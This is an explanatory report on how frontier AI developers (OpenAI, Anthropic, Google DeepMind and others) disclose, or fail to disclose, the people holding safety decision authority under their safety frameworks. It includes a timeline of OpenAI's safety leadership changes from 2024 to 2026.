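# Public disclosure of who holds safety decision authority at AI developers

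## What counts as disclosing who holds safety decision authority?

Frontier AI developers are companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Several of them publish a safety framework, which is a policy on which model capabilities the company treats as dangerous, what safeguards those capabilities require, and who decides whether training or release may go ahead. The people who make that decision, and those who advise them or can overrule them, hold safety decision authority. A company can describe this authority in detail on its website without disclosing who holds it.

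*Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) describes frontier safety policies as having two steps. The developer first sets capability thresholds, levels of ability beyond which continuing without more protection could be too dangerous. It then commits to adding safeguards if a model reaches a threshold, and to halting further scaling and deployment if those safeguards fall short. The first of these policies were Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. Such policies were voluntary when Pistillo wrote in early 2025, but law in California and the European Union now affects them.

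Someone has to decide whether a model has crossed a safety threshold. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches the High threshold for biology and chemistry when it can give "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to a novice who wants to create a known threat. OpenAI runs automated tests with cutoff scores set in advance, but it treats those scores as indications and leaves the decision to "holistic judgment". It must then judge whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which it defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. Two careful people could reach opposite decisions from the same results, so a developer needs people to make these decisions as well as rules. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, includes accountability, meaning internal and external oversight,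 in its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

### Who recommends, who decides, who oversees

The phrase "the company decided" covers three jobs: reading the evidence and recommending a course, making the decision and thereby accepting whatever risk remains, and overseeing the decider, with or without the power to undo the decision. The difference matters most after something has gone wrong. A reviewer who missed a danger has failed in a different way from an executive who overrode a reviewer's warning, and outsiders cannot tell which happened unless they can see who did which job.

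OpenAI's framework is a good example because its text separates the jobs. Version 2 dates from 15 April 2025. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* on 18 August 2026 that a new version was coming, but none had been found as of December 2026. OpenAI (2026) also published a Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 to cover its legal obligations, and described the older document as still the foundation of its approach.

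Before a release under version 2, OpenAI puts the model through the automated tests and compiles the results in a Capabilities Report. The report goes to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), a group of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. The SAG can find that the model has crossed a threshold, find that it has not, or ask for deeper testing, for example by outside experts. A model over a threshold also needs a Safeguards Report, which lists the ways severe harm could occur, the protections against each, and the remaining risk. The SAG can then recommend deployment, ask for more evidence that the protections work, or find them insufficient and propose different conditions.

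The Safety Advisory Group (SAG) sends its recommendation to "OpenAI Leadership", which OpenAI defines as "the CEO or a person designated by them". Leadership makes all final decisions, including whether to deploy. It can also decide without the SAG's participation, and OpenAI states that the group has no ability to "filibuster". Leadership appoints the SAG's members to one-year terms and also appoints its chair, who has the final say within the group. The board of directors' Safety and Security Committee (SSC) sits above Leadership. The committee can see the process, review decisions and require reports from Leadership. The text gives the power to reverse a decision to the board.

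The SAG does not fit neatly under any one of the three labels. It mostly advises, but it also makes the final decision on whether the framework covers a model when that is unclear, and a model outside the framework does not have to go through the rest of the chain.

In its framework, OpenAI identifies all three bodies by title but names nobody. The CEO comes closest to being named, since anyone can look up who runs OpenAI, but the framework adds "or a person designated by them", and version 2 does not promise to publish a designation. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which announced version 2, describes the SAG only as "a cross-functional team of internal safety leaders", without giving names or the number of members. Judging by these documents, the SSC's members are the easiest to identify, although they are the furthest from the decision. Their names appear outside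 the framework. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit to whose board the committee belongs, named Zico Kolter as its chair when announcing that Paul Christiano was joining.

A later post, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026), makes the chain of authority somewhat less clear. It says that the company's determinations "may be reviewed with" the SAG and overseen by the SSC. Under version 2, the SAG reviews every deployment within the framework's scope. The word "may" could be loose drafting, or it could mean the review had become optional. The sentence also doesn't specify who makes the determinations.

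### Four things a developer can publish

Role disclosure means publishing that a post or committee exists and has certain powers. Holder disclosure means publishing who currently holds the post or sits on the committee. Change disclosure means announcing that an officeholder has left or a new one has arrived. Decision disclosure means naming the person who made a particular decision, such as approving a specific release.

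A developer can easily provide some of the four without the others. If OpenAI published a list of SAG members, the list could be out of date within a year, because the terms last a year. Without change disclosure, the public would have to wait for a reporter, a leak or an edited online profile to reveal the change. The detection lag is the time between the change and the first public report of it.

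Suppose a developer has a published framework much like OpenAI's, in which a review group recommends, the chief executive or a designate decides, and a board committee oversees. In January the chair of the review group leaves for a competitor and a deputy takes over. By March a new model is ready, and the chief executive hands the release decision to the head of product. The review group recommends two more weeks of testing, but the head of product releases the model without it, as the framework permits. The developer then publishes a system card (the technical report that accompanies a model) with test results, a description of the safeguards and a statement that "we" judged the remaining risk acceptable.

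Role disclosure is complete here, because anyone can learn from the framework which bodies exist and what each may do. Holder disclosure fails because the developer has not named the chair or the designate, and change disclosure fails because there is no public record of the January handover. The system card also contains no decision disclosure, and this omission probably misleads readers most. They would naturally assume that the chief executive approved the release and did so on the review group's advice. Both assumptions are wrong, even though the developer published nothing false.

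The imagined developer would also have kept every promise like those OpenAI makes in version 2. OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major deployment decisions, with redactions where necessary, but not who made the decisions or what the SAG recommended. Internally, OpenAI documents the SAG's decisions and reasoning, and employees may ask for a summary of the recommendation, within limits for highly sensitive information. Employees can therefore find out whether Leadership followed the SAG's advice in cases where the public cannot.

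A company can announce a safety decision without saying who made it. In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, OpenAI used the words "We now believe" when it designated Astra as the first model to reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, the higher of the two levels in its framework. In early August, OpenAI had already slowed its next model because of the model's cyber capabilities. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) pointed out that the company had not said who made that decision.

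### When there is no name beside the title

If an outsider looks for the holder of a safety post and finds nobody, there are at least five possible explanations, and some are much more worrying than others.

| Situation | Inside the company | What would settle it for an outsider |
|---|---|---|
| Vacant post | Nobody holds it, and the duties lapse or pass to a superior by default | Notice that the last holder has left and has no successor yet |
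| Unnamed holder | Someone does the job as normal | The name |
| Interim holder | Someone does the job for now, perhaps with less standing to resist a release | The name, and the fact that the appointment is temporary |
| Merged post | Another officeholder has taken on the duties beside their own | Notice of which post absorbed them |
| Post dropped from the framework | The job may continue or may have ended, but the framework no longer assigns it anything | An entry in the framework's change log |

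The last of these has already happened at OpenAI. The first version of the framework, a beta from December 2023 (OpenAI, 2023), made a Preparedness team responsible for designing and running the evaluations, keeping a scorecard of risk levels, watching for unknown kinds of risk, and sending a monthly report to the SAG, Leadership and the board. Version 2 does not mention a Preparedness team, and none of the twelve entries in its change log records the removal, although one covers the governance process. Yet the team continued to exist, and in August 2026 a spokesperson told The Next Web that OpenAI had not disbanded it.

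Version 2 also does not mention the Head of Preparedness, the manager in charge of OpenAI's work on catastrophic risks. The nearest phrase is "the safety organization leader", with whom the SAG is to oversee the framework. The post may matter a great deal in practice, but version 2 does not make it a framework-defined role, meaning one to which the framework itself gives a duty or power. OpenAI could therefore leave the post empty without departing from version 2.

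The August dispute also shows how hard the situations are to tell apart as they unfold. The Financial Times had reported that OpenAI disbanded the team at the end of July and split its work among existing teams. OpenAI denied disbanding the team but, as The Next Web noted, did not contest the division of the work. Its spokesperson said that the research leads for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risk and for AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, "our head of safety". Dylan Scandinaro, who had run preparedness, had moved to work on the implications of self-improving AI. The headship of the team could therefore have been vacant, merged into Jain's job or abolished. It was also unclear whether Jain's own role was permanent. Yeniçağ's *Yapay zeka devinde yeni sarsıntı*, a Turkish newspaper report and not strong evidence, had described her appointment as temporary when her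 predecessor left in July. The spokesperson did not call it temporary in August, either because she had since become the permanent head or because the spokesperson had omitted the qualifier.

OpenAI had not previously named her as the executive this work reported to, so the denial also disclosed who held safety decision authority. The company issued the denial to correct a newspaper story.

### What the Seoul commitments ask for

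The main international text on safety frameworks is the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). In it, sixteen organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, voluntarily undertook to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks before the next summit, in France. Under paragraph VI, signatories will develop and keep reviewing internal accountability and governance frameworks, "assigning roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources" to do so. Under paragraph VII, they will be transparent with the public about how they implement paragraphs I to VI, except where that would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree disproportionate to the benefit to society.

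Neither paragraph requires names, and a chart of titles would satisfy the wording of both. It could be argued that together they come close to requiring names, because a company carries out paragraph VI by giving a role to somebody, and paragraph VII calls for openness about how it does so. A company that preferred to keep its officeholders anonymous could also try the exceptions, perhaps on the ground that named staff would attract harassment or recruiters, though it would have to explain why a name is so sensitive. The commitments do call for public updates when a signatory's approach evolves, but a new person in an old post is hard to describe as a new approach.

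In its progress report before the French summit, OpenAI (2025) presented the Preparedness Framework as its way of managing frontier risk. Pistillo collected critics' complaints about safety frameworks in the same period. They concerned vague thresholds, narrow scope and the difficulty of checking compliance from outside, and none concerned the anonymity of the people who apply the frameworks.

Under Paragraph VII, a company that withholds details from the public should still share them with "trusted actors", such as its home government. A government could therefore learn who approved a release even if the public did not, although the commitments do not specify that names be shared even with trusted actors.

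## Which developers name the people who hold these roles?

Anthropic and OpenAI have each publicly named the people in some of their safety framework roles, but the names are scattered across company posts, press reports and a stock market filing, and some of the information is old. The table shows what was known as of December 2026, though its entries for the other five developers rely on texts they published in 2025 and may have revised since. "Not established" means that the question is open, not that the company is known to have withheld a name.

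| Developer | Roles in the safety framework | Holders publicly named | Where the name appears | Last change announced? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | CEO and Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) decide; board and Long-Term Benefit Trust oversee, and must approve some risk reports | CEO; RSO (Jared Kaplan, last named October 2024); all four current trustees | Company posts; stock market filing for the board | RSO: yes, October 2024. Trust: yes, October 2026 |
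| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group (SAG) recommends; CEO or a designate decides; Safety and Security Committee (SSC) oversees | CEO; SAG chair (Sandhini Agarwal, last named April 2025); SSC chair and newest member | SAG chair: press report that also quotes a spokesperson. SSC: company posts | SAG: no public statement was found. SSC: yes, September 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | Internal councils review and approve response plans (February 2025) | Leaders of two councils (April 2025) | Company post | Not established |
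| Meta | A leadership team approves releases (2025) | Not established | Not established | Not established |
| Microsoft | Executive officers in charge of AI governance, or their delegates, approve deployment (2025) | Not established | Not established | Not established |
| Amazon | Senior leadership approves safeguards (2025) | Not established | Not established | Not established |
| xAI | "Risk owners" for particular risks (2025) | Not established | Not established | Not established |

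### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer

Anthropic has committed to having a Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) since its first safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* of September 2023, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by the AI governance research centre GovAI. Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, describes the RSO as "a designated member of staff who is responsible for the implementation of this policy", but its governance section does not name the person.

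The RSO approves decisions on developing or deploying models, based on the company's risk assessments. The RSO also reviews major contracts for consistency with the policy, checks that its implementation has enough resources, receives staff reports of possible breaches, and decides how to interpret the policy. The CEO and the RSO jointly propose changes to the policy, which the board must approve.

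The RSO can also trigger an external review. Under version 3.0, Anthropic publishes Risk Reports, which explain how dangerous it believes its models are and why it thinks going ahead is justified. If a report covers a model above a certain level of capability and the public copy is "significantly redacted", at least one external reviewer must examine it. A report counts as significantly redacted if the RSO, the CEO, the board or the Trust judges that it is.

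Sharma (2026), a member of an international AI standards committee, writes in the opinion piece *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* that Anthropic's CEO and RSO together make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate and on the development or deployment plans that follow from it. The RSO therefore helps to decide, whereas the members of OpenAI's SAG mostly advise. The public should be able to name both of the people who answer for these decisions at Anthropic.

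Of the two people who hold these roles, Dario Amodei is easy to identify. He took a public position when he became Anthropic's CEO, and his name is on the cover of the company's stock market filing. Finding the other person's name takes some research.

Anthropic last announced a change of RSO in October 2024, along with version 2.0 of the policy. Jared Kaplan took over from Sam McCandlish, according to AI Productivity, a summary site and not strong evidence. Both are co-founders; Kaplan was also chief science officer, and McCandlish stayed on as chief technology officer. The disclosure was close to complete because it identified the old and new RSOs and the other job each held.

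Anthropic was also hiring a Head of Responsible Scaling at the time. No public statement was found on whether anyone got the job. The governance section of version 3.0 assigns duties to the RSO but none to a Head of Responsible Scaling, so Anthropic may have filled the post without announcing it, merged it into another job, or dropped it.

Anthropic has issued seven more versions of the policy since the handover. The newest one found is version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective 8 July 2026. Anthropic (2026) keeps a detailed and sometimes candid log of the changes on its web page for the policy. In October 2024 it used the log to admit that one round of model evaluations had finished three days late, and in April 2026 to explain a rewording of what "compress two years" of AI progress into one meant. None of the entries up to version 3.3 names the RSO. The changelog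 inside the policy document doesn't name the RSO either. Its entry for version 2.0 records that Anthropic expanded the RSO's duties, but not that a new person was taking them on.

Anthropic's post about version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy does not mention the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), though the February 2026 rewrite would have been a natural time to repeat the name. In the post, Anthropic (2026) said it wanted to increase "the transparency and accountability of our decision-making" and described its new Risk Reports, new safety roadmap and plans for external review.

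Kaplan is probably still Anthropic's RSO. No public statement was found that he has left the post, and Anthropic announced the previous change, which is some reason to expect that it would announce the next. But the last statement found that names him as RSO was twenty-six months old by December 2026. In the policy's governance section, Anthropic promises to "maintain the position" and to publish changes to the policy, but it doesn't commit to telling the public about a new RSO.

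Outsiders can learn more from an officer's name than from the title alone. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October 2026 to sell shares to the public, gives the co-founders jointly 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. If Kaplan is still RSO, the officer who approves deployments also belongs to the group that holds this majority. Investors may find that reassuring or worrying, but they can weigh it only if they know who the RSO is.

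Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, found it unclear from Anthropic's prospectus who has the final say on releasing a powerful but potentially dangerous model. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, told him that he had not seen an explicit requirement to defer to the board on such questions. The answer is in the Responsible Scaling Policy, a separate document, and the name of the second decision-maker is in a third document, from two years earlier.

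### OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group

At OpenAI the trail is thinner, and the one name found for the SAG comes from a journalist.

In April 2025, Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reported that Joaquin Quiñonero Candela had stepped down as Head of Preparedness. An OpenAI spokesperson told the newsletter that the company had recently put "all governance under the Safety Advisory Group". Obsolete identified the group's chair as Sandhini Agarwal, who had been at OpenAI for five years. No OpenAI announcement of her appointment was found.

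The report also said the SAG's leadership rotates in one-year terms, an arrangement meant to combine continuity with "fresh and timely perspectives". Agarwal's term was already running in April 2025, so it must have ended by April 2026. No public statement was found on whether OpenAI replaced her, gave her another term or left the chair empty. No list of the other members was found either, from 2025 or since.

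The public therefore does not know who had the final say within the SAG in September 2026, when OpenAI placed Astra at the Critical level. It could have been Agarwal in a second term, or someone never publicly linked to the job.

We found no public statement that Altman has designated anyone to make the final decision in his place. He may well have made each major release decision himself, but OpenAI has not said so publicly.

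OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026. The announcement lists what the framework covers, including incident response, security and advice from external experts, but it names no officeholders, and its author line reads "OpenAI". It is unclear whether the framework itself names anyone.

OpenAI has given far more publicity to its Head of Preparedness, a post to which the Preparedness Framework assigns no power, than to the chair of the SAG. When Dylan Scandinaro became Head of Preparedness in 2026, he and Altman both posted about it on X, and the technology press reported it. Techyes' *Openai poached its new safety executive from anthropic*, which reproduces one such report, noted that he had come from a safety job at OpenAI's main competitor.

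### Google DeepMind's councils

Google DeepMind assigns safety decisions to councils. Under the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, when a model reaches an alert threshold (a test result suggesting that a dangerous capability may be near), staff draw up a response plan, and corporate governance bodies review and approve it. The framework gives three examples of these bodies: Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Compliance Council. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people across most kinds of mental work.) That version also has the AGI Safety Council periodically check how the company applies the framework.

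The framework identified these bodies by title, but Google DeepMind named some of their leaders in an April 2025 post, *Taking a responsible path to AGI*. According to the post, Shane Legg, a co-founder and the company's chief AGI scientist, led the AGI Safety Council. Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, and Helen King, then senior director of responsibility, co-chaired the Responsibility and Safety Council. The post did not list the other members of either council.

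The company published the three names itself, in a post about its approach to safety, which was more than OpenAI had volunteered about the SAG. The post was twenty months old by December 2026, and it is unclear whether all three people still hold those positions.

Even if the names were up to date, a reader could not tell which council had approved the response plan for a given model, because the framework gave the three councils only as examples. Knowing that Legg led one council and that Ibrahim and King led another therefore does not do much to show who made the decision. It is also unclear whether the model cards for the company's recent Gemini models identify the council that reviewed each model.

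### Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI

In their 2025 frameworks, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI described the people in charge by rank or function. Meta referred to a leadership team that could approve a model, ask for more testing or require more safeguards. Microsoft left the final decision to the executive officers responsible for its AI governance programme, or to their delegates. Amazon had its evaluators report dangerous results to the chief security officer, the lawyers and the senior vice president over the team that built the model. Its senior leadership approved the safeguards. An outsider could probably work out who some of these executives were, because large companies publicise their top managers. Microsoft's delegates would be much harder to identify, and so would xAI's "risk owners", the staff it planned to make responsible for particular risks.

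### Are overseers easier to identify than deciders?

In the documents described so far, names are harder to find for roles closer to the decision. Two oversight bodies, the SSC at OpenAI and the Long-Term Benefit Trust at Anthropic, provide a test of whether this pattern is real. Both have changed members recently.

Altman sat on the SSC, which now oversees him, until September 2024, when OpenAI announced that he was leaving and that the committee would become independent (Morris, 2024, *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board*). The new chair was Zico Kolter, a computer scientist, and the other members were Adam D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman. The episode is a good argument for naming members as well as describing committees, because a reader who knew only that a safety committee oversaw OpenAI's management could not have known that the chief executive was on it or noticed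 when he left.

The committee's powers have since become more explicit. Stokel-Walker describes a memorandum of understanding between OpenAI and California's attorney general, agreed in October 2025 as part of the company's restructuring. It allows the SSC to require changes to safety procedures, including halting a release, even when the model would otherwise meet OpenAI's own safety thresholds. A few days later, Fortune (2025) carried an Associated Press interview with Kolter, who by then led a panel of four. He said the committee's concerns covered "the entire swath of safety and security issues", not only existential ones. The interview shows one practical use of naming the people who hold these roles, since a reporter who wanted to know how the SSC understood its job knew whom to ask.

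Paul Christiano's appointment shows how fully a company can announce a role when it chooses to. The OpenAI Foundation published the exact terms, under which he became a full director of the nonprofit, a member of the SSC and a non-voting observer on the commercial company's board. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) was slightly wrong when it reported on 9 September that he was joining both boards. Readers who relied on it would have counted an extra vote on the commercial board.

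The Foundation also disclosed a conflict of interest. It described Christiano as a senior technical advisor at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which evaluates frontier models. It said in a footnote that in that role he will recuse himself from all matters involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations, a commitment that outsiders can monitor.

The SSC's membership is only partly confirmed. The Foundation's September 2026 announcement names Kolter and Christiano. The names found for the other three members date from September 2024, although the Associated Press still counted four members in November 2025. If nobody has left, the committee now has five members.

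The record for Anthropic's Trust is more up to date. Its members have no financial stake in Anthropic, and it can appoint and remove four of the company's seven directors. Since version 3.2 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, of April 2026, the Trust can also request external reviews of Risk Reports, and it must approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers. Sharma points to a stronger power, which applies when Anthropic's case for going ahead rests heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risks that other companies' AI already creates. The board and the Trust must then both explicitly approve the Risk Report.

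The Trust's membership changed several times in 2026. Mariano-Florentino (Tino) Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, joined in January, and Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, joined in July. Anthropic announced both appointments. In August, Cuéllar left to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer.

Anthropic announced in a single post that a trustee had joined its management, that he had stepped down from the Trust, and that the Trust would choose a successor. The Trust is meant to hold the company to its mission. The post does not give the date he stepped down, so the detection lag, the time between his departure and its disclosure, cannot be calculated exactly.

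Business Standard's *Anthropic appoints Mariano-Florentino Cuellar as first global affairs chief*, a Reuters report, said the Trust then had four members. It is designed for five, so Cuellar's departure left two seats open. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, reported on 21 October that Stubbs had filled one of them. The other members were Neil Buddy Shah (the chair), Richard Fontaine and Bernanke. No public statement was found that anyone has since taken the fifth seat.

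Anthropic's board also has a safety and risk committee. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, another Reuters report, was based on the October filing and listed the committee's members as Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official.

| Oversight body | Members on the latest public record | Date of that record |
|---|---|---|
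| OpenAI Safety and Security Committee | Zico Kolter (chair), Paul Christiano | September 2026 |
| | Adam D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone, Nicole Seligman | September 2024 |
| Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust | Neil Buddy Shah (chair), Richard Fontaine, Ben Bernanke, Christopher Stubbs; one seat vacant | October 2026 |
| Anthropic board safety and risk committee | Vas Narasimhan, Chris Liddell | October 2026 |

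At OpenAI, every member of the SSC has been named at some point, two of them within the past few months. The SAG handles far more of the decisions, but the only person on record for it is a chair whose term has ended.

Anthropic's disclosures fall short mainly because they are dated. As of December 2026, it had last named its trustees two months earlier and its RSO, Kaplan, more than two years earlier. If Kaplan is still RSO, a reader can name everyone whose approval a difficult Risk Report needs, though they may have to look up some directors in the filing. A reader can't do anything comparable for a release at OpenAI.

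Google DeepMind does not fit the pattern, because the people it named in 2025 led internal councils. Three companies are too few to establish a rule for the industry, and too little is on record about the other four to count them.

The law explains at most part of the difference. Companies selling shares have to disclose their directors but not their internal reviewers, which may account for what is known about Anthropic's board committee. It doesn't account for what is known about the Trust, because trustees are not directors, and Anthropic announced Cuéllar's and Bernanke's appointments months before its public filing of October 2026. Much of what these companies publish is voluntary. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, said it is hard to judge how well they are governed because they are "not required to make very much public".

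A better explanation is probably that companies announce the appointments that make them look good. Bernanke, Stubbs and Christiano all brought reputations made elsewhere, and the announcements dwell on their careers. Scandinaro held an internal post, but he too came from outside, from a competitor. Announcing that the SAG chair had passed from one employee to another would not improve OpenAI's image in the same way, and with one-year terms the company would have to do it every year. If so, Anthropic's openness about Cuéllar is also weaker evidence than it looks, since the company was presenting a prominent hire and could hardly do so without mentioning the seat he had left.

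Kaplan's appointment counts against this explanation. Anthropic announced it even though he was a co-founder taking over from another co-founder, with no outside prestige to advertise. A developer can evidently announce a routine internal handover with little downside. But this 2024 appointment is the exception among the handovers found at these companies.

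## How did changes in OpenAI's safety leadership become public?

Between July 2024 and August 2026, most changes in OpenAI's safety leadership became public because a reporter found out or the person involved posted about it. OpenAI usually confirmed a change when asked. The main exception was the hiring of Dylan Scandinaro as Head of Preparedness in February 2026, which chief executive Sam Altman announced himself.

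Most of the changes concern two management posts, the Head of Preparedness and the head of safety systems. The head of safety systems has the wider job, and the two jobs overlap. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) listed alignment (getting models to behave as their developers intend) and the company's tests for dangerous capabilities among the responsibilities of the last permanent head of safety systems.

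Version 2 of OpenAI's framework assigns no duties to the Head of Preparedness. The "safety organization leader" it mentions is plausibly the head of safety systems, but we found no public statement confirming this.

| Post | Publicly known holder | From | Until |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head of Preparedness | Aleksander Mądry | 2023 | July 2024 |
| | Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, at first with Lilian Weng | July 2024 | March 2025 |
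| | None | March 2025 | February 2026 |
| | Dylan Scandinaro | February 2026 | About July 2026, by press accounts |
| | None | About July 2026 | |
| Head of safety systems | Lilian Weng | Not established | November 2024 |
| | Johannes Heidecke | 2024 | July 2026 |
| | Saachi Jain, as interim head | July 2026 | Last named in August 2026 |

### July 2024: Mądry moves to other research

Mint's *'Things to move fast'* reports that OpenAI announced the Preparedness team in 2023 with Mądry, an MIT professor, in charge. In July 2024, OpenAI moved him to a job focused on AI reasoning. The Information, a technology news site, was the first to report the move.

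The best evidence for the date of Madry's reassignment is CNBC's *OpenAI reassigns top AI safety executive Aleksandr Madry*. CNBC's sources said it happened the previous week, less than a week before a group of Democratic senators wrote to Altman about safety on Monday 22 July. OpenAI must therefore have reassigned him between 16 and 21 July. The news was public by Tuesday 23 July, two to seven days later.

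Altman quickly confirmed on X that Mądry was working on a new and very important research project. Reuters' *OpenAI assigns new project to AI safety leader Madry in revamp* (2024) first appeared at 4:38 pm that Tuesday, and its 7:15 pm update opened with his confirmation. *OpenAI reassigns AI safety leader Madry, The Information reports* (Kaur and Biswas, 2024), a fuller copy of the same story, also quoted him as saying that Candela and Weng were taking over the team "as part of unifying our safety work". A spokesperson said Mądry would have a bigger role in the research organisation, and OpenAI told CNBC that he would still do core safety work.

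The public had successors' names within hours of the first reports, but it was less clear who would run the team. Altman named two people, while The Information had named a third, the researcher Tejal Patwardhan, as the one who would manage much of the work. Kaur and Biswas also reported that Candela and Weng were taking over "in the meanwhile", which made the arrangement sound temporary. No public statement was found that Mądry returned to the post.

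Altman did not explain why Mądry's role changed. CNBC reported that OpenAI had "removed" Mądry, while Altman's account reads more like a promotion. A former senior employee later told the newsletter Obsolete that Mądry had at one point been the only person in a safety-focused role "who was empowered at all". OpenAI left the press to discover the move, even though Mądry had been its most influential safety manager, if this one anonymous opinion is right.

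The post also had a larger role under the framework in 2024 than it has had since. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, the version then in force, Mądry ran the team that supplied the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) with its evidence. By the time OpenAI publicly welcomed a new Head of Preparedness in 2026, the team had no duties under the framework.

Weng, one of the two people Altman had named, left OpenAI in November 2024. Heidecke succeeded her as head of safety systems, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026). Reports of his exit two years later give only the year he took over, so it is unknown how long his appointment took to become public.

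### Spring 2025: a LinkedIn post and a spokesperson's reply

Candela left Preparedness around the last week of March 2025. He announced it on LinkedIn on 14 April, writing that three weeks earlier he had given up management and become an "intern" on a team working on healthcare uses of AI. His LinkedIn profile now listed him as the former Head of Preparedness. Obsolete reported the news the next day.

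An OpenAI spokesperson told Obsolete that Candela had been closely involved in preparing the company's new framework and would probably still work on preparedness "in some capacity". OpenAI published that framework, version 2, the same day, shortly after Obsolete had asked for comment. Nothing found shows that the inquiry affected the publication date, although the timing looks suspicious. OpenAI must have been working on a document of that length well before Obsolete's inquiry.

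The spokesperson's reply gave more information than the LinkedIn post that prompted it. The spokesperson named Sandhini Agarwal as chair of the SAG and said the group had been working under her for two months, or since about mid-February. She was "functionally heading up all of the governance work", according to the spokesperson, including decisions about which protections a model needed.

Agarwal had held one of the most important safety roles at OpenAI for about two months before the earliest known public report of it. OpenAI disclosed her role only in answer to questions about someone else's job. Version 2 did not name her or any other member.

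Some employees may have known no more than the public. A former employee told Obsolete that details of safety procedures were "very siloed" inside OpenAI, and that it was never really clear what the company had promised or who was working on it. If that experience was common, a published list of the people with authority over safety decisions would have helped staff too.

### Was the post vacant for ten months?

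OpenAI had no publicly known Head of Preparedness from about 24 March 2025 until 3 February 2026, a little over ten months. On 27 December 2025, Altman posted on X that the company was hiring for the job. The listing offered $555,000 a year plus equity (Rogelberg, 2025, *OpenAI is hiring a ‘head of preparedness’ with a $550,000 salary*).

The post was arguably vacant, because Candela described himself as its former holder, OpenAI announced no successor, and it later recruited for a post with the same title.

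In April 2025, however, an OpenAI spokesperson told Obsolete that the company had consolidated all governance under the SAG and that several teams now shared the preparedness work. On this account, the post of Head of Preparedness no longer existed, so it was not vacant. The dates give this some support, because Agarwal had begun leading the SAG about a month before Candela left, which looks more like a planned reorganisation than a sudden vacancy. OpenAI also left the Head of Preparedness out of Version 2 entirely, which fits this account.

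OpenAI went looking for someone to fill the role, perhaps because the shared arrangement had left gaps. Altman gave a different reason, though both could be true. In the post Rogelberg quotes, he said that the models were "starting to present some real challenges" and that OpenAI needed to better understand how people could abuse them. The company had also warned that month that some of its upcoming models could pose a "high" cybersecurity risk.

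Most likely, OpenAI dropped the post in the spring of 2025, decided by the winter that it wanted one person in charge again, and revived it. An outsider in the summer of 2025 could not have known whether the post was discontinued or just vacant, though OpenAI could have clarified this in one sentence.

The quiet handover also made later coverage less accurate. Rogelberg described Mądry as the previous Head of Preparedness, and Mint went straight from Mądry's reassignment to the new search. Both left out Candela, who had held the post for about eight months. A reader of either article would have concluded that OpenAI went seventeen months without a Head of Preparedness before it advertised the job, when the gap was actually nine months.

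OpenAI handled the next appointment very differently. Altman announced Scandinaro's hiring on X on Tuesday 3 February 2026 (Tang, 2026, *OpenAI fills safety job listed at $555,000 with hire from rival Anthropic*). Mint dates the post to 4 February, presumably because it was already Wednesday in India. According to his LinkedIn profile, Scandinaro had worked at Anthropic until that month, so the public learned of his move almost as soon as it happened.

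Altman wrote that Scandinaro would "lead our efforts to prepare for and mitigate these severe risks". Tang, relying on the job listing, wrote that Scandinaro would be responsible for ensuring that OpenAI develops and deploys its systems safely. Under version 2, his role as Head of Preparedness did not give him the power to stop a dangerous release, though readers would naturally infer from this description that it did. He may have been a member of the SAG, but no public statement on that was found.

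### July 2026: Wired sees the memos

On 10 July 2026 Wired reported that Heidecke was leaving OpenAI. He had told staff that week, and Wired had seen internal memos about the change.

PYMNTS, Stan and Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* all drew on Wired, so they count as a single source. The central facts are still firm because Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, thanked Heidecke in an on-the-record statement to Wired and said he looked forward to "Mia Glaese's leadership across research and safety".

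Chen had told employees much more in a memo, according to PYMNTS. He wrote that the safety teams would now report to Glaese, who was moving from vice president of research and head of alignment to a larger role as vice president of research and safety. Jain would become interim head of safety systems under her. Chen explained that OpenAI was training models faster and releasing them more often, and so had "bigger coordination challenges around safety" than before. Stan added that the company was looking for a permanent successor to Heidecke.

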